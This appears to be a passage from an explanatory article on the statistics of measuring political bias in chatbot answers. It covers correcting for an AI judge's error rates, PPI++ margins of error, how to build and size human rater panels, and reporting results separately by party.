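Without a correction, right-leaning answers look biased more than twice as often as left-leaning ones. Correcting with each side's own error rates brings both back to 10%. For right-leaning answers, the calculation is (0.27 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.7 = 0.10.

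The last row uses the average sensitivity (0.8) and the average specificity (0.875) for both sides. This gives the correct overall rate of 10%, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would think the correction had worked. But it widens the false gap between the sides from 15.5 to 23 points and produces an impossible negative rate for left-leaning answers.

AI models make different errors on the political left and right. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models identified far-left content with 19.2% accuracy and far-right content with 2.0% accuracy.

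*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. The correction divides by this quantity, which is at most 0.02 for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.02, even if the judge never flags a fair answer by mistake. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate then becomes an error of at least 50 points in the corrected rate.

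### Margins of error with an imperfect judge

A corrected rate is uncertain because the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to account for the uncertainty in all three. An AI judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968).

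The researchers then drew 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the observed rate. They also drew new values for sensitivity and specificity that reflected the size of the calibration set, and applied the formula. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing whole papers matters because pairs from the same paper resemble each other. For political answers, evaluators could draw whole topics.

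The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviews came from humans, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested. Applying a judge's error rates on left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones would require the same kind of assumption, and the example with 27% and 11.5% shows how wrong it can be.

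*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers an alternative called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of all answers than of the sample, the sample probably contained too few biased answers, so the method raises the estimate. A number λ (lambda) scales this adjustment, and the method sets it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate.

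To compare the methods, suppose that people label a random sample of 200 answers from each side in the example, and the judge grades another 1,000. These are the approximate 95% margins of error around the true rate of 10%:

| Method | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels without the judge | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.7 points | ±6.2 points |
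| PPI++ | ±3.8 points | ±3.5 points |

The error-rate correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is slightly more precise than the human labels alone, but the AI judge is too inaccurate to add much. If this judge were as accurate as the one that compared reviews, the margin of error with PPI++ would be about ±2.9 points.

An advantage of error-rate correction is that once evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct its verdicts on a new chatbot without new human labels, whereas PPI++ needs human labels for that chatbot's own answers. This is valid only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new chatbot as on the one used to measure them. Those rates could change if the new chatbot hedges more or has a subtler slant.

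Evaluators can also shorten the interval by choosing which answers humans label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes adapting the calibration sample as labels come in. In the example, most of the uncertainty about right-leaning answers comes from estimating the specificity, because 90% of the answers are fair and could be falsely flagged. Extra labels for fair answers would therefore help more than extra labels for biased ones.

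None of these intervals accounts for the human raters' own bias. Suppose 10% of the answers on each side are biased, and the raters catch 80% of those, but they also wrongly flag 10% of the fair right-leaning answers and 5% of the fair left-leaning ones. They would report a rate of 17% for right-leaning answers and 12.5% for left-leaning ones. With enough labels, every method in the table would reproduce these incorrect rates with a narrow margin of error.

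*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) describes a related problem in studies that use AI labels to estimate how one variable affects another. Human labels contain random errors, which weaken the estimated effect. Correcting the AI-based estimate to match the human-based one can therefore move it away from the true effect. In the paper's example, coders judge whether a television advertisement tells a story, and two human coders rarely agree completely. Raters are unlikely to find it easier to agree on whether a political answer is fair.

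### Who should sit on the panel

The choice of raters should depend on what the score is meant to show. If a company wants to say that Americans find its chatbot even-handed, it needs a representative sample of Americans. If it wants to say that both parties accept the answers as fair, it needs enough members of each party to report each party's ratings separately. Checking whether an answer gives the current inheritance tax rate correctly requires people who know the tax code. It therefore makes sense to have specialists grade accuracy and a politically mixed panel grade fairness.

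Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade themselves, partly because AI grades of political bias often differ from what Americans perceive, and partly because the public wouldn't trust the result. The second reason would hold even if the AI grades were accurate. But Hall concedes that public perception is an imperfect standard, because people can see slant in a true statement. Scoring accuracy and fairness separately would at least show when that happens.

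If the available raters don't match the population, analysts can give more weight to people from underrepresented groups. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* combines this kind of adjustment with ratings from AI judges told to act as people with particular characteristics. "Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right if either the weights or the predicted ratings are right. It may depend mainly on the weights, because the models that Giorgi and colleagues tested imitated real groups poorly. Weighting can't fix a panel with only two Republicans, because their individual views would count as the opinion of half the country.

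Raters should work without seeing the AI scores, as the annotators in the blind conflict study did, and preferably without seeing the models' names.

### How many raters are enough

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per item, with enough items in common to compare the raters' severity. That is reasonable for estimating the quality of individual answers, but comparing political groups requires many more raters in total.

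Suppose raters' severity has a standard deviation of one point within each party, and five Democrats and five Republicans score every answer. The difference between the two party averages then has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 points, even if each person scores thousands of answers. A real difference of one point could easily go unnoticed. With 100 people from each party, the standard error falls to 0.14. Having many people rate a few answers each, as in the slant study, is therefore a much better way to measure the difference between parties than having a few people rate everything.

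The three people who checked the AI judges in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the judges' ratings, but they rated only 100 answers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.73. The correlation would also be just as high if the judges placed every answer two points too far to the left.

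The study assumes that any bias in its judges stays about the same across experimental conditions, so comparing conditions cancels it out. Testing this assumption would require human ratings of answers from at least two conditions, but the volunteers rated answers from only one.

Asking raters to compare two texts can help, because a rater who sees everything as left-wing can still say which of two arguments is further to the left. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked over 1,500 British crowdworkers about single arguments and pairs of arguments from a television debate programme. When three people judged whether a single argument was political, their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.305). Other crowdworkers compared pairs of political arguments, with some choosing the more left-wing one and others the more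 right-wing one. The two resulting rankings had an alpha of 0.889.

Those two figures exaggerate the advantage of comparisons, because the higher one is for rankings that combine thousands of judgments and the lower one is for individual raters. On individual pairs, all three raters gave the same response only 28% of the time when choosing the more left-wing argument and 22% when choosing the more right-wing one. Random choices among the three possible responses would have matched 11% of the time. Paired comparisons can give a stable ranking, but only with many raters or many pairs.

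### Averaging the parties or reporting each

An average across parties can hide the disagreement that a test of political fairness should reveal. If Democrats give a chatbot 7.6 for fairness and Republicans give it 6.0, the average is 6.8, the same as if both had given it 6.8.

Reporting each political group's results separately also shows which conclusions depend on who is on the panel. In Hall's later round, both parties saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. A company choosing among the five could rely on the direction of slant for those three whichever party it asked, but not for the other two. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt similarly compare AI models' credibility ratings of 47 news outlets with ratings from experts and from each political camp separately. This comparison can show whose biases a model shares.

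Evaluators can calibrate an AI judge twice, once on Democrats' scores and once on Republicans'. If a chatbot scores higher than its rival under both calibrations, the ranking doesn't depend on which party's standard evaluators use. If the order changes, they should publish both results.

Party isn't always the right way to group raters. For hate speech, whether raters belong to the group a comment is about may matter more, and for inheritance tax, it might be whether they expect to inherit. Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the ratings, because with enough groups to choose from, some will differ by chance. If they must combine the groups' ratings into a single number, they should also fix each group's weight in advance. Otherwise a chatbot's score could change between years only because more Republicans answered the survey.
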